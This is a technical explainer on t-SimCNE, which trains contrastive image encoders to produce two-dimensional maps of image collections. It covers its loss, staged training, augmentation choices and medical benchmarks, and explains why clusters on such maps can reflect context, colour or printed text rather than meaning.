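$$\ell_{\text{SimCLR}}(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

This is the InfoNCE loss again, with the other views in the batch as negative samples. The temperature $\tau$ controls how steeply the similarity falls as the angle grows. Researchers building on the work of Chen and colleagues usually set it to 0.5 for small images.

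The cosine takes no account of how long the vectors are. Write $\tilde z = z/\|z\|$ for a vector rescaled to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$, so

$$\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau) = \text{const} \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\|\tilde z_i - \tilde z_j\|^2}{2\tau}\right)$$

The constant cancels in the loss, leaving the bell curve that SNE applies to distances on the map. SimCLR is therefore close to a neighbor embedding, except that its map is a sphere in 128 dimensions. *Your Contrastive Learning Is Secretly Doing Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (2022) develops the same correspondence more generally.

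Böhm and colleagues had another reason to think that far fewer than 128 dimensions might be enough. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) reports that a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet left some of its 128 output dimensions unused. This redundancy doesn't imply that two dimensions are enough.

Cutting the output from 128 numbers to two fails because the output vectors are rescaled to length 1, which in two dimensions puts every image on a circle. An image's position is then a single angle, and each group of images can border only two others. With three output numbers, the vectors lie on a sphere, which could be flattened like a globe. Böhm and colleagues also tried this, and the kNN accuracy on the sphere was 74% for CIFAR-10 and only 16% for CIFAR-100.

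They dropped the rescaling instead, so that $z$ can lie anywhere on the plane. Keeping the bell curve would have brought back SNE's crowding problem, so they replaced it with t-SNE's heavy-tailed kernel, also called the Cauchy kernel. With $d_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|$, the t-SimCNE loss is

$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{1/(1 + d_{ij}^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} 1/(1 + d_{ik}^2)}$$

For example, a batch of three images gives six views. If view $i$ lies at distance 1 from its partner and at distances 3, 3, 7 and 7 from the other four, the similarities are 0.5 for the partner, 0.1 for each view at distance 3 and 0.02 for each view at distance 7. They add up to 0.74, so the loss is $\ln(0.74/0.5)$, or about 0.39.

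If one of the views at distance 3 moves to distance 1, the sum rises to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.82. Moving a view from distance 7 to distance 3 raises the loss much less, to 0.49. Moving the partner from distance 1 to 0.5 lowers the original loss to 0.26. Training therefore pulls matched pairs together and pushes nearby unrelated views away, while views that are already far away have little effect.

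The new loss can fall to zero when partners coincide and everything else is very far away. SimCLR's loss always stays above zero because vectors on a sphere can be no further apart than opposite poles. With 1,024 images per batch and $\tau = 0.5$, its lowest possible value is about 3.65. The values of the two losses are therefore not directly comparable.

### Three stages of training

The encoder in these experiments was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that returns 512 numbers per image. The projection head had one hidden layer of 1,024 units and an output layer. When Böhm and colleagues trained this network on CIFAR-10 with two outputs from the start, the map reached 80% kNN accuracy after 1,000 epochs (passes through the collection). Training for 5,000 epochs raised the accuracy to 87% but took almost three days, and many clusters still seemed unable to separate.

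A linear classifier on the 512-number vectors inside the network reached 93% accuracy after ordinary SimCLR training, but only 85% after 1,000 epochs of training with two outputs and 89% after 5,000. Having only two outputs therefore limited the encoder as well as the map. This may be because a group of points on a plane has to pass through any other group in its way, whereas in 128 dimensions it can nearly always go around.

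Böhm and colleagues therefore let the encoder learn in 128 dimensions first:

1. For 1,000 epochs, they trained the whole network with 128 outputs, using the Cauchy kernel on ordinary distances.
2. They replaced the output layer with a new one that had two outputs and random weights. For 50 epochs they trained only this layer, about 2,000 weights, and froze the rest.
3. They unfroze everything and trained for another 450 epochs, starting from a learning rate a thousand times smaller than before.

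The second stage protects the encoder's weights, which are already good. The output layer starts out random and scatters the images over the plane, so the first corrections are large and would otherwise pass back into the encoder.

The table gives kNN accuracy with 15 neighbors, averaged over three runs. "Euclidean" stands for the loss with ordinary distances and the Cauchy kernel, and "cosine" for SimCLR's loss.

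| Training | Outputs | Epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Hours, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine (SimCLR) | 128 | 1,000 | 91.1% | 58.0% | 12.0 |
| Euclidean | 128 | 1,000 | 90.1% | 54.5% | 12.9 |
| Euclidean, two outputs from the start | 2 | 1,000 | 80.0% | 33.2% | 11.9 |
| Euclidean, two outputs from the start | 2 | 5,000 | 87.0% | not run | 65.4 |
| Staged, cosine first | 2 | 1,500 | 90.1% | 46.7% | 17.5 |
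| Staged, Euclidean first (t-SimCNE) | 2 | 1,500 | 89.4% | 51.1% | 18.9 |
| Staged, Euclidean first | 2 | 1,000 | 88.3% | not run | 11.8 |
| Staged, Euclidean first | 2 | 500 | 85.8% | not run | 6.0 |

Böhm and colleagues ran everything on one consumer graphics card from 2018, except for the 5,000-epoch run, which used a data-centre card. Staged training helps even when computing time is limited, since six hours of it scored nearly six percentage points higher than twelve hours of direct training.

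Reducing SimCLR's output from 128 dimensions to two lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about seven on CIFAR-100. Many of the errors on CIFAR-100 are between related classes. When Böhm and colleagues scored the map on the dataset's 20 broader categories, such as flowers or large outdoor scenes, accuracy was 68%.

The best loss for the first stage is less clear than the benefit of training in stages. Starting with the cosine loss gave a slightly better score on CIFAR-10 and a clearly worse one on CIFAR-100. Böhm and colleagues preferred starting with the Euclidean loss because it led to crisper clusters and a lower final loss (2.7 against 3.2 on CIFAR-10, using the same loss function in the final stage). They suggest this may be because, under the Euclidean loss, the 128-number vectors of different classes had markedly different lengths, so even a random output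 layer produced a reasonable first map. They saw no such pattern under the cosine loss.

Vector length still carries information under the cosine loss. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes SimCLR networks that produced shorter vectors for images less like the training data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave slightly shorter vectors to CIFAR-10 test images than to training images, and much shorter ones to CIFAR-100 images. These differences in length are of little help in laying out the classes.

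Dropping the rescaling is not always safe. In *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), ordinary contrastive learning scored 66.0 with cosine similarity and 10.6 with plain negative distances. Böhm and colleagues lost only one point on CIFAR-10 when they changed both the distance and the kernel. The heavy-tailed kernel may make unscaled vectors workable, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

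The kernel alone doesn't produce a good map either. *Your Contrastive Learning Is Secretly Doing Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* independently proposed the same kernel, under the name t-SimCLR. The kernel helped most when the output had few dimensions. With eight, t-SimCLR reached 81.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while SimCLR reached 80.8% with 128 in the same set-up. But Böhm and colleagues note that the two-dimensional version of t-SimCLR had a kNN accuracy of 57%.

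The scores were stable over the three runs, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point on both collections. The maps changed more. Clusters moved when the random seed changed, although the maps looked similar once Böhm and colleagues had flipped them to match as closely as possible. Even a fixed seed doesn't reproduce a map exactly, because some graphics-card operations aren't deterministic. The absolute position of a cluster therefore carries no information, and an arrangement of clusters is worth interpreting only if it recurs across runs.

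Böhm and colleagues trained on all 60,000 images, including the 10,000 in the test set. Training used no labels, so the test is a fair measure of how well the map groups images, but it doesn't measure how well the network places images it has never processed. According to its documentation, the *tSimCNE* package has one command that trains the network and another that returns coordinates for any set of images, including new ones. The documentation's example also trains on the training and test images together, with a shorter schedule of 500, 50 and 250 epochs.

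### Augmentations decide what counts as similar

t-SNE derives its affinities from distances between feature vectors. In t-SimCNE, a pair has an affinity only if it consists of two views of the same image, and the user determines what those views look like. *Your Contrastive Learning Is Secretly Doing Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* puts it in these terms: the augmentations specify the input similarities.

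Two different photographs can end up side by side because their views overlap, even though the loss never pulls them together directly. A tight crop of one horse may show little more than brown flank and grass, and so may a crop of another horse. The network gives these near-identical crops near-identical positions, and each crop draws the other views of its own photograph toward it. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses this effect in a simplified model of pixels. Cropping brings images of the same class closer, and adding a random change of brightness can halve the remaining minimum distance between them. Changing colours without cropping does much less. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on SimCLR features reached 56.3% with cropping and colour changes together, and 18.8% with colour changes alone.

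Shifting the colours of each crop separately is useful partly because it makes colour an unreliable cue for matching crops. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could otherwise match them by colour alone, regardless of what they depict.

Chen and colleagues included rotation among the augmentations and tested how much information about it remained in the features. A small classifier using the encoder's output could tell which of four rotations an image had undergone 67.6% of the time. With the projection head's output, its accuracy fell to 25.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. This loss is harmless in SimCLR, since users discard the head and keep the encoder's vectors. But a t-SimCNE map is the head's output, so it may lack a property that the augmentations vary even if the encoder still represents it.

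Augmentation often fails to remove a property completely, so it is safer to assume that it only reduces the property's influence. On the CIFAR-10 map, cars still fell into groups partly by colour, although training had shifted the colours at random.

Later work has questioned how much augmentations matter. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) retrained DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder from Meta, with progressively fewer augmentations. After training on 142 million images, a version that used only cropping and masking reached 83.4% on ImageNet, against 84.4% with the full set. They also tested a version that applied the same colour change to both views of an image, which keeps the training images just as varied but doesn't train the network to ignore colour. This version lost 1.3 points when trained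 on the smallest dataset, ImageNet's standard training set, and 0.4 on the largest. They conclude that augmentations help mainly by adding to the supply of varied images, and that the invariance they enforce is secondary.

This result is of limited use to someone mapping a collection. t-SimCNE trains on the collection itself, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of images, and DINOv2 also performed worse without augmentations when its training set was small. Classification accuracy also captures only part of what makes a map useful. Two encoders can have the same ImageNet accuracy even though only one of them separates images by colour, and that difference would change what a viewer finds in the map.

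Moutakanni and colleagues found that the standard augmentations can reduce performance on unfamiliar material. With cropping alone, accuracy on traffic signs rose from 80.3% to 85.1%, and the score on one set of chest X-rays rose from 80.0 to 82.5. On company logos, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 76.9%. No single set of augmentations was best for all of these datasets.

Astronomers face the same choice with galaxies, which have no natural upright position. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) lists rotation, cropping and added noise as the usual augmentations for galaxy images, and calls the assumption that they do not change the target "itself a modelling choice". In *Systematic analysis of jellyfish galaxy candidates in Fornax, Antlia, and Hydra* (2024), a search for similar galaxies returned the same kinds of object whatever the query image's rotation, probably because the encoder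 had trained on random rotations.

### Blood cells, tissue and skin

In *Self-supervised Visualisation of Medical Image Datasets*, Nwabufo, Böhm and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning on maps. A cell under a microscope has no right way up, so they added rotations to t-SimCNE's usual augmentations. One version used quarter turns and vertical flips. Another rotated images by any angle and filled the empty corners with the average colour of the dataset's image borders.

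They used five public collections. Leukemia (18,365 images) and BloodMNIST (17,092) show single blood cells. PathMNIST (107,180) and PCam16 (327,680) contain small patches cut from slides of bowel and breast tissue, respectively. DermaMNIST (10,015) shows skin lesions, which they sorted into moles and everything else. The images are 28 by 28 pixels, except in PCam16, where they are 96 by 96.

Besides kNN accuracy, they computed the silhouette score. For each point, let $w$ be the average distance to points of its own class and $b$ the average distance to points of the closest other class. The point's score is

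$$s = \frac{b - w}{\max(w, b)}$$

and the score of the map is the average over all points. A point at an average distance of 2 from its own class and 8 from the next one scores 0.75. The kNN accuracy depends on whether the classes mix, and the silhouette score on how wide the gaps between them are. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy first and then the silhouette score.

| Map | Leukemia | BloodMNIST | DermaMNIST | PathMNIST | PCam16 |
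|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SimCNE, usual augmentations | 86.3% / 0.13 | 90.4% / 0.40 | 77.3% / 0.13 | 97.2% / 0.45 | 92.6% / 0.04 |
| t-SimCNE, with quarter turns and flips | 94.4% / 0.33 | 93.0% / 0.44 | 77.5% / 0.11 | 98.0% / 0.48 | 93.1% / 0.05 |
| t-SimCNE, with rotation by any angle | 95.1% / 0.52 | 92.9% / 0.50 | 80.1% / 0.13 | 97.3% / 0.41 | 90.8% / 0.05 |
| t-SNE of SimCLR features, with quarter turns and flips | 95.9% / 0.23 | 95.8% / 0.35 | 80.8% / 0.14 | 98.4% / 0.25 | 96.4% / 0.13 |
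| t-SNE of ImageNet ResNet-18 features | 82.0% / -0.11 | 78.1% / 0.13 | 81.9% / 0.14 | 87.2% / 0.17 | 86.7% / 0.04 |
| t-SNE of pixels | 69.0% / -0.09 | 73.2% / 0.07 | 78.0% / 0.08 | 56.9% / -0.05 | 76.9% / 0.02 |

Rotation helped most on the leukemia images, where accuracy rose by almost nine points and the silhouette score quadrupled. With quarter turns and flips, even a class of 78 cells formed a clear group. On the tissue patches, quarter turns helped a little and free rotation hurt. Nwabufo and colleagues suggest that free rotation hurt there because tissue patches have relevant detail up to the edge, some of which rotates out of the frame, whereas a blood cell sits in the middle of its picture.

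In a control experiment on CIFAR-10, adding quarter turns and vertical flips to the training lowered accuracy from 89% to 76%. Photographs of ships and horses have a right way up, so a network that has to ignore orientation loses a useful cue.

They also removed the usual augmentations one at a time, while keeping free rotation. Without cropping, accuracy dropped from 95.1% to 79.7% on Leukemia and from 97.3% to 59.8% on PathMNIST, which is close to the score for raw pixels. Removing the colour shifts lowered accuracy by 13 points on Leukemia but by only three on the other two collections in this test. Removing the conversion to grey made little difference, and slightly improved accuracy on PathMNIST.

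No method did well on DermaMNIST. About two thirds of its images show moles, so always guessing "mole" would score about 67%, and t-SimCNE's usual version did no better than t-SNE on raw pixels. Nwabufo and colleagues suspect that the images are too small to show what matters medically, or that there are too few of them. The second explanation can't fully account for the poor results, because the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet don't depend on the number of skin images, and they gave only 81.9%. A test on the original, larger photographs would be more informative, but they didn't run one.

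The silhouette scores for PCam16 are near zero for a different reason. The dataset has only two labels, tissue with and without metastases, but the t-SimCNE map also separated types of tissue within each label. Points with the same label were therefore often far apart, which lowers the score even if the separation is medically sensible.

On the PCam16 map, the patches changed from one shade of violet to another between opposite corners, probably because laboratories had left the slides in the stain for different lengths of time. Random colour shifts during training hadn't removed the difference. Nwabufo and colleagues would like to extend t-SimCNE so that it ignores such technical variation. That would help a pathologist comparing tissues, but it would hide staining differences from someone checking the quality of the collection.

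### Matched pairs from repeated measurements

Hand-made augmentations rely on a guess about which differences are irrelevant, but in some experiments this can be learned from the data. *TRACE* (Schmors, Gonschorek and colleagues, 2025) adapts t-SimCNE to recordings of nerve-cell activity, where researchers show the same stimulus many times. For each cell, TRACE splits the repeats at random into two halves and averages each half. The two averages form the matched pair, so the network learns to ignore whatever varies between repeats. TRACE uses t-SimCNE's loss, but a single stage of training with two outputs was enough.

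In a simulation, the first 25 seconds of each 30-second response were noise, and two types of cell differed only in the last five. When the noise was strong, t-SNE and UMAP couldn't separate the two types because the noisy part dominated the distances between recordings. TRACE could, because the noise differs between the two averages while the signal is similar in both.

TRACE's advantage was much smaller on 71,021 real recordings from the mouse visual system. Its kNN accuracy for four known response types was 69.7%, against 70.7% for t-SNE and 69.9% for UMAP. It did better on the adjusted Rand index, which compares clusters found on the map with the known types (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), scoring 0.28 against 0.24 for t-SNE and 0.23 for UMAP. Schmors and colleagues also trained a version that used the same loss but made its matched pairs with generic augmentations, such as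 random changes of amplitude and timing. Its accuracy was 64.0%. Since the loss was the same, the difference of almost six points reflects the choice of matched pairs.

The approach needs repeated measurements, which ordinary photo collections don't contain. The losses are easier to apply to other data. *Node Embeddings via Neighbor Embeddings* (2025) uses the same family of losses to embed graphs, with the Cauchy kernel in two dimensions and on the unit sphere in 128 dimensions.

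### Mapping the features of a ready-made encoder

Training t-SimCNE on 60,000 thumbnails takes nineteen hours. An existing encoder can process the same images in minutes, leaving only t-SNE or UMAP to run. Böhm and colleagues recommend this faster route for a first look, but the groups overlap more on the resulting maps. On the CIFAR images, a clustering program found groups that matched the labels much better on t-SimCNE's maps than on maps made with an existing encoder.

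A pretrained encoder works better when the collection closely resembles its training data. On the leukemia images, ImageNet features scored 13 percentage points lower than t-SimCNE with free rotation. A larger network did worse, with ResNet-152 scoring 72.9% and ResNet-18 scoring 82.0%.

Both studies used ImageNet classifiers as their ready-made encoders, but self-supervised encoders trained on far more images have since become the usual choice. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), DINOv2 was the first of these to produce general-purpose features competitive with CLIP's, and it performs well on many tasks without further training. Neither Böhm and colleagues nor Nwabufo and colleagues compared t-SimCNE with DINOv2 features, so their results don't show that t-SimCNE would still do better. DINOv2 users can't choose the hand-made augmentations used to train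 it.

An intermediate option is to train SimCLR on the collection and then run t-SNE on its features, which takes about two thirds as long as t-SimCNE. As on CIFAR, this approach had higher kNN accuracy than t-SimCNE on all five medical collections when the augmentations matched. t-SimCNE had higher silhouette scores on the blood cells and on PathMNIST, and Böhm and colleagues found that subclasses and outliers stood out more clearly on its maps. This makes the maps easier to read, but wide gaps alone are not evidence that the groups are distinct in the data.

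t-SimCNE can also place new images on an existing map, which Böhm and colleagues give as another argument for it. This is an advantage only over standard t-SNE, because a parametric UMAP or a network trained to copy a layout can do the same with features from any frozen encoder, with the losses in accuracy described earlier.

Training a network from scratch is rarely practical for a very small collection. *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) includes a t-SNE map of 733 microscope images, made from the features of an encoder trained to match images with the instrument's settings. When coloured by one setting at a time, the map showed a smooth gradient for detector gain and bands for pixel size. These patterns need cautious interpretation, according to the paper, because the features also reflect image content, so each setting is only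 one of several influences on a point's position.

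## What the clusters mean, and when nearness is not similarity of meaning

Even if the projection distorts nothing, so that neighbours on the map always have similar feature vectors, the encoder can represent two images alike for several reasons. The images may show the same kind of thing (semantic similarity), share a setting or an accompanying object (contextual similarity), or match in colour or viewpoint. All of these can place two images equally close together on the map, so distance alone doesn't show how they are similar.

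### What the groups on the CIFAR maps have in common

Böhm and colleagues annotated their t-SimCNE map of CIFAR-10 by looking through the images in each prominent cluster. Many of the ten classes had split into separate clusters, which they had not expected and which the dataset's labels do not record. The table sorts their findings, with a few from the CIFAR-100 map, by the most obvious property the images share.

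| Shared property | Groups within one class | Groups that cross class boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Sailboats apart from other ships; ostriches and emus apart from small birds | Forests beside pines, oaks, maples and willows |
| Colour | Metallic, colourful and bright red cars; horses by colour | Bright red cars beside red fire trucks; black cats merged with black dogs |
| Viewpoint or framing | Bird heads; horse heads; ships from the air and from sea level | |
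| Background | | Birds in flight among airborne planes |
| Accompanying object | Horses with riders | Flatfish among people |

Some entries could go in more than one row. A bird in flight and an airliner both appear against the sky, but they also have outstretched wings and similar outlines, and inspecting the images can't separate the two explanations. Similarly, red cars and fire trucks are both red and both vehicles.

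The flatfish in the CIFAR-100 map are the clearest case of contextual similarity. The map separated most of the dataset's 20 broader categories well, with animals mostly on the right and manufactured objects on the left, but flatfish were in the cluster of people. Böhm and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that many showed a fisherman holding up the catch.

The horses with riders probably form a group because they too have a person in the picture. CIFAR-10 has no class for people, so these horses became a subgroup of the horses. CIFAR-100 has five such classes (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), and the flatfish were grouped with them. In the kNN accuracy, the flatfish count as errors and the ridden horses as successes, although the encoder may be using the same cue for both. Böhm and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-100 classes are not always a reliable guide to everything an image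 contains.

The same map also shows that an encoder can distinguish some classes better than others. This one separated orchids, sunflowers, roses, tulips and poppies, but mixed the five classes of people together. A tight cluster may therefore contain differences that matter a great deal to the viewer.

### Checking what makes two images similar

Looking at a cluster reveals what its images have in common, but they usually have several things in common, and the encoder may use only one. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced the similarity of two images back to their pixels. They started from the dot product of the feature vectors, where $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the vector of image $x$:

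$$\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x') = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

An existing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through the network and divides each $\Phi_k(x)$ among the pixels that produced it. Doing this for both images and multiplying the results gives each pair of pixels, one from each image, a share of the similarity. Summing these shares over small patches shows, for instance, how much of the similarity comes from a face in one photograph and a face in the other.

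They applied this to ImageNet photographs of fish, using SimCLR, CLIP and Barlow Twins, another self-supervised encoder trained on pairs of altered views. In the examples they show, all three encoders matched the photographs by the people in them and responded little to the fish. CLIP relied on faces in particular. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' reliance on people to cropping. If a person stands in the middle of the photograph, most crops contain part of that person, which is enough to match the crops. The flatfish on the CIFAR-100 map fit this account well, since t-SimCNE uses the same kind of training.

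A few example pairs can't show how common the problem is, so the researchers also trained simple classifiers on the features, one for 16 kinds of fish and one for eight kinds of truck. They tested the fish classifier only on photographs containing people, with the classes rebalanced, and the truck classifier on photographs with a logo added.

| Encoder | Fish, all test images | Fish, with people only | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added |
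|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Supervised classifier | 86.2% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The supervised network also lost two points on fish with people, so these photographs may be harder. Barlow Twins lost far more, 7.5 points, while CLIP lost only 2.7. The logo affected CLIP more than the people did, but had almost no effect on the other networks. These networks are all ResNet-50 versions of encoders from 2020 and 2021, so the percentages are for an older generation.

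### Why a classifier's features hide subclasses

The islands inside the CIFAR classes disappear when the encoder is a supervised classifier. Böhm and colleagues trained one with the same architecture and augmentations as their SimCLR network, so neither can account for the difference. They report the lack of structure but don't explain it. The training loss may be the reason.

Write $h$ for the feature vector of an image, $c$ for its correct class and $w_k$ for the weights that the last layer uses to score class $k$. Leaving out constant offsets, the usual classification loss and the direction in which it pushes the features are

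$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(w_c^\top h)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top h)}, \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network currently gives to class $k$. The push depends on the image only through these probabilities. If a horse's head and a ridden horse both get 90% for "horse" and the same small probabilities for the other classes, the loss pushes their vectors in exactly the same direction. Nothing in the loss rewards the network for keeping them apart.

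With ten classes, the loss also depends only on the differences between the ten scores, which vary along at most nine directions in a 512-dimensional feature space. Two horses can differ along the other 503 without affecting the loss, so some variation within a class can survive. But when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, the vectors of each class can converge almost to a single point, which researchers call neural collapse.

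Contrastive training pushes images of two horses apart, so it rewards the network for encoding any property that distinguishes them and survives the augmentations, such as a rider, a close-up view or a brown coat.

Training a network as a classifier obscures subclasses only within the labels it was trained on. ImageNet has separate labels for 16 kinds of fish, so a network trained on them has to distinguish those kinds, and a map of its features can show several groups in a collection that labels them all "fish". To find subclasses within the training classes themselves, analysts sometimes subtract each class's average feature vector before making the map.

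### Some features take up more of the representation than others

Even a property that the network needs can be hard to find on a map. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to predict several properties of each input at once, with a separate output for each. By "feature" they mean such a property, for example an object's colour, not one of the numbers in a feature vector. The properties were statistically independent and each determined exactly one output, so none was more useful to the network than another.

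In the simplest experiment, a small network learned to report two properties of strings of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which can't be worked out from any three of them. The remaining inputs were noise. The network reported both properties without error on new strings.

They then measured how much of the variation in the network's last hidden layer each property explained. With $\phi(x)$ for the 64 numbers in that layer, shifted to have an average of zero, $f(x)$ for the value of the property and $W$ for the best linear prediction of one from the other, the share is

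$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W f(x) - \phi(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports shares of over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one. The network performed equally well on both, so its accuracy did not reveal the gap.

One cause of the gap is that the network learns the easy property first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated. A second cause is that a network can compute a hard property in more than one way. To tell whether exactly one of two switches is on, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each method produces different patterns in the hidden layer, which a measurement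 of the final answer alone misses. The gap disappeared once the researchers trained the network on the hard property first and also counted every pattern of that property's inputs.

Frequency matters too. Among equally difficult properties, those present in 10% of the training examples explained less of the variation than those present in 50%, although the network identified both kinds almost perfectly. An uncommon property in a photo collection could therefore be hard to see on the map even if the network detects it reliably.

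Lampinen and colleagues also tested networks on artificial images of objects with ten possible colours, textures and shapes. Colour was the easiest to learn, since a single pixel can reveal it. In plain convolutional networks, it also took up the largest share of the features. ResNets, the type of network that t-SimCNE uses, also learned colour first, but their features were biased towards shape. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced every property to two categories, the ResNets' bias shifted to colour and texture. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could also reverse the bias in the small networks, depending on the optimiser. It seems to be generally true that some properties dominate, but it is hard to predict which ones will do so in a new encoder.

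A network can make substantial use of a property that accounts for only a small share of the variation in its hidden layer. The researchers shifted the hidden layer along the direction that distinguished the two values of the hard property. This changed the network's answer about that property on every test input, while its answers about the easy property changed only when the shift was extremely large. The hard property needed a smaller shift than the easy one, as expected if it takes up less of the variation.

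### What this means for a map

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation, so it favours dominant properties by design. On a plot of the first two components, the easy property divided the inputs into two clean clusters. The hard property appeared only on the third component. With two, three and four easy properties, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. In one network, the first two components were enough to recover the easy property perfectly, but recovery of the hard property was at chance.

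Similarity analyses have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by measuring the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlating the two sets. In the follow-up, networks trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Some networks that performed the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks that performed easier tasks on the same inputs.

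Neighbor embeddings also start from distances, and the reported shares give a rough estimate of the effect. In a simple case, the total variation is scaled to 1, and both properties split the inputs evenly and are unrelated to everything else. If the easy property explains 50% of the variation and the hard one 5%, the remaining 45% contributes an average of 0.9 to the squared distance between two random inputs. Differing on the easy property adds 2.0, and differing on the hard one adds 0.2. An input's nearest neighbors will therefore nearly all share its easy property. They will also tend to share its hard property, but random differences in the remaining variation can often outweigh a difference on that property.

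t-SNE can still pick up the weaker signal because it works locally. Among inputs that agree on the easy property, the hard one may be the largest systematic difference left. This matches what Lampinen and colleagues found when they ran t-SNE on their small networks. With one easy property, the hard one separated the clusters quite visibly, more so than with PCA. With four, it became difficult to tell that a further property was dividing the clusters without marking its values on the plot. Five two-valued properties can produce 32 combinations, and a viewer who sees that many islands has little to show which property separates any two of them.

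Lampinen and colleagues judged these t-SNE plots by eye, for small networks with at most five properties. UMAP begins with a similar list of neighbours, so it probably behaves in much the same way, but this is an inference, as is extending the findings to photographs. An image encoder may represent hundreds of properties, and if a hundred contributed equally, a difference in one would add only 0.04 to an average squared distance of 2. Lampinen and colleagues expect any typical visualisation of a realistic network to lose some complex but important properties among the easier ones.

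Cats and dogs can overlap on a map even when the encoder distinguishes them, and a classifier trained on the full vectors may separate them easily. The patterns that do appear are still worth studying. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easily found properties do affect what the network does. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the strong signals because those are the ones they can detect.

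Dominant properties can also influence anything built on the features. The researchers trained a new classifier on a network's features, using a label that both properties predicted equally well. When both predicted the label weakly, the classifier relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable predictors, it relied increasingly on the easy property.

### Text, background and company in current encoders

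Most maps of photographs now start from a ready-made encoder, and how it was trained affects which properties dominate. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with the same architecture on the same ten million images, but only CLIP also got the captions. A simple classifier on either encoder's features reached about 66% on ImageNet. They then looked for pairs of images to which one encoder gave a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the other gave one below 0.5. The pairs that only CLIP placed close together tended to show the same kind of object or contain similar writing, while DINO's pairs shared colours or a visual style.

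Their numerical check supports only part of this. For images that each showed a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP kept the characters further apart. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were very close, at 0.497 and 0.478, and the two encoders may not use the same scale of similarity. The encoders differed more clearly on finer categories. CLIP's features identified car models with 74.7% accuracy and DINO's with 54.1%, so a map of CLIP's features might well show groups of cars that are missing from a map of DINO's.

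Writing in images can determine how CLIP's features cluster. *Scendi Score* (2024) describes a set of images with misleading words printed across them, in which the main directions of variation in CLIP's features corresponded to the words. After the researchers removed the direction associated with the text, the images clustered by what they showed. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) examines CLIP and the image encoders of three newer multimodal models, from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. All four have internal features that respond to writing in otherwise unrelated pictures, including advertisements, product labels and watermarks. One feature in InternVL responds to typewriter keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal.

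Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) show in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* that the two largest DINOv3 models respond to the meaning of words printed on images, even though they were trained without captions. Their predecessor, DINOv2, groups images by visual content and largely ignores what printed words mean. The researchers printed each word on 96 backgrounds and subtracted the vector of a matching image in which a scrambled texture replaced the letters. They averaged these differences for each word, then subtracted the average over all words. The result is the direction in which that word moves an image's vector, compared with other words.

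In both large DINOv3 models, the capital was among the ten words with the closest directions, out of 1,560 candidates, for 60% of countries. The figure was 55% for a CLIP model and at most 2% for the DINOv2 models. Words also pointed toward photographs of the things they name. In DINOv3-H, the smaller of the two large models, the correct object class was among the ten closest out of 1,000 for 64.5% of the words tested, compared with 32.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1% or less in DINOv2. The researchers don't know where these associations come from. DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, which often contain text.

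A picture with the word "tiger" on it may therefore shift toward the tigers on a DINOv3 map. But the shift may be too small to change the picture's neighbors, because averaging over 96 backgrounds reveals effects that could be tiny in a single image.

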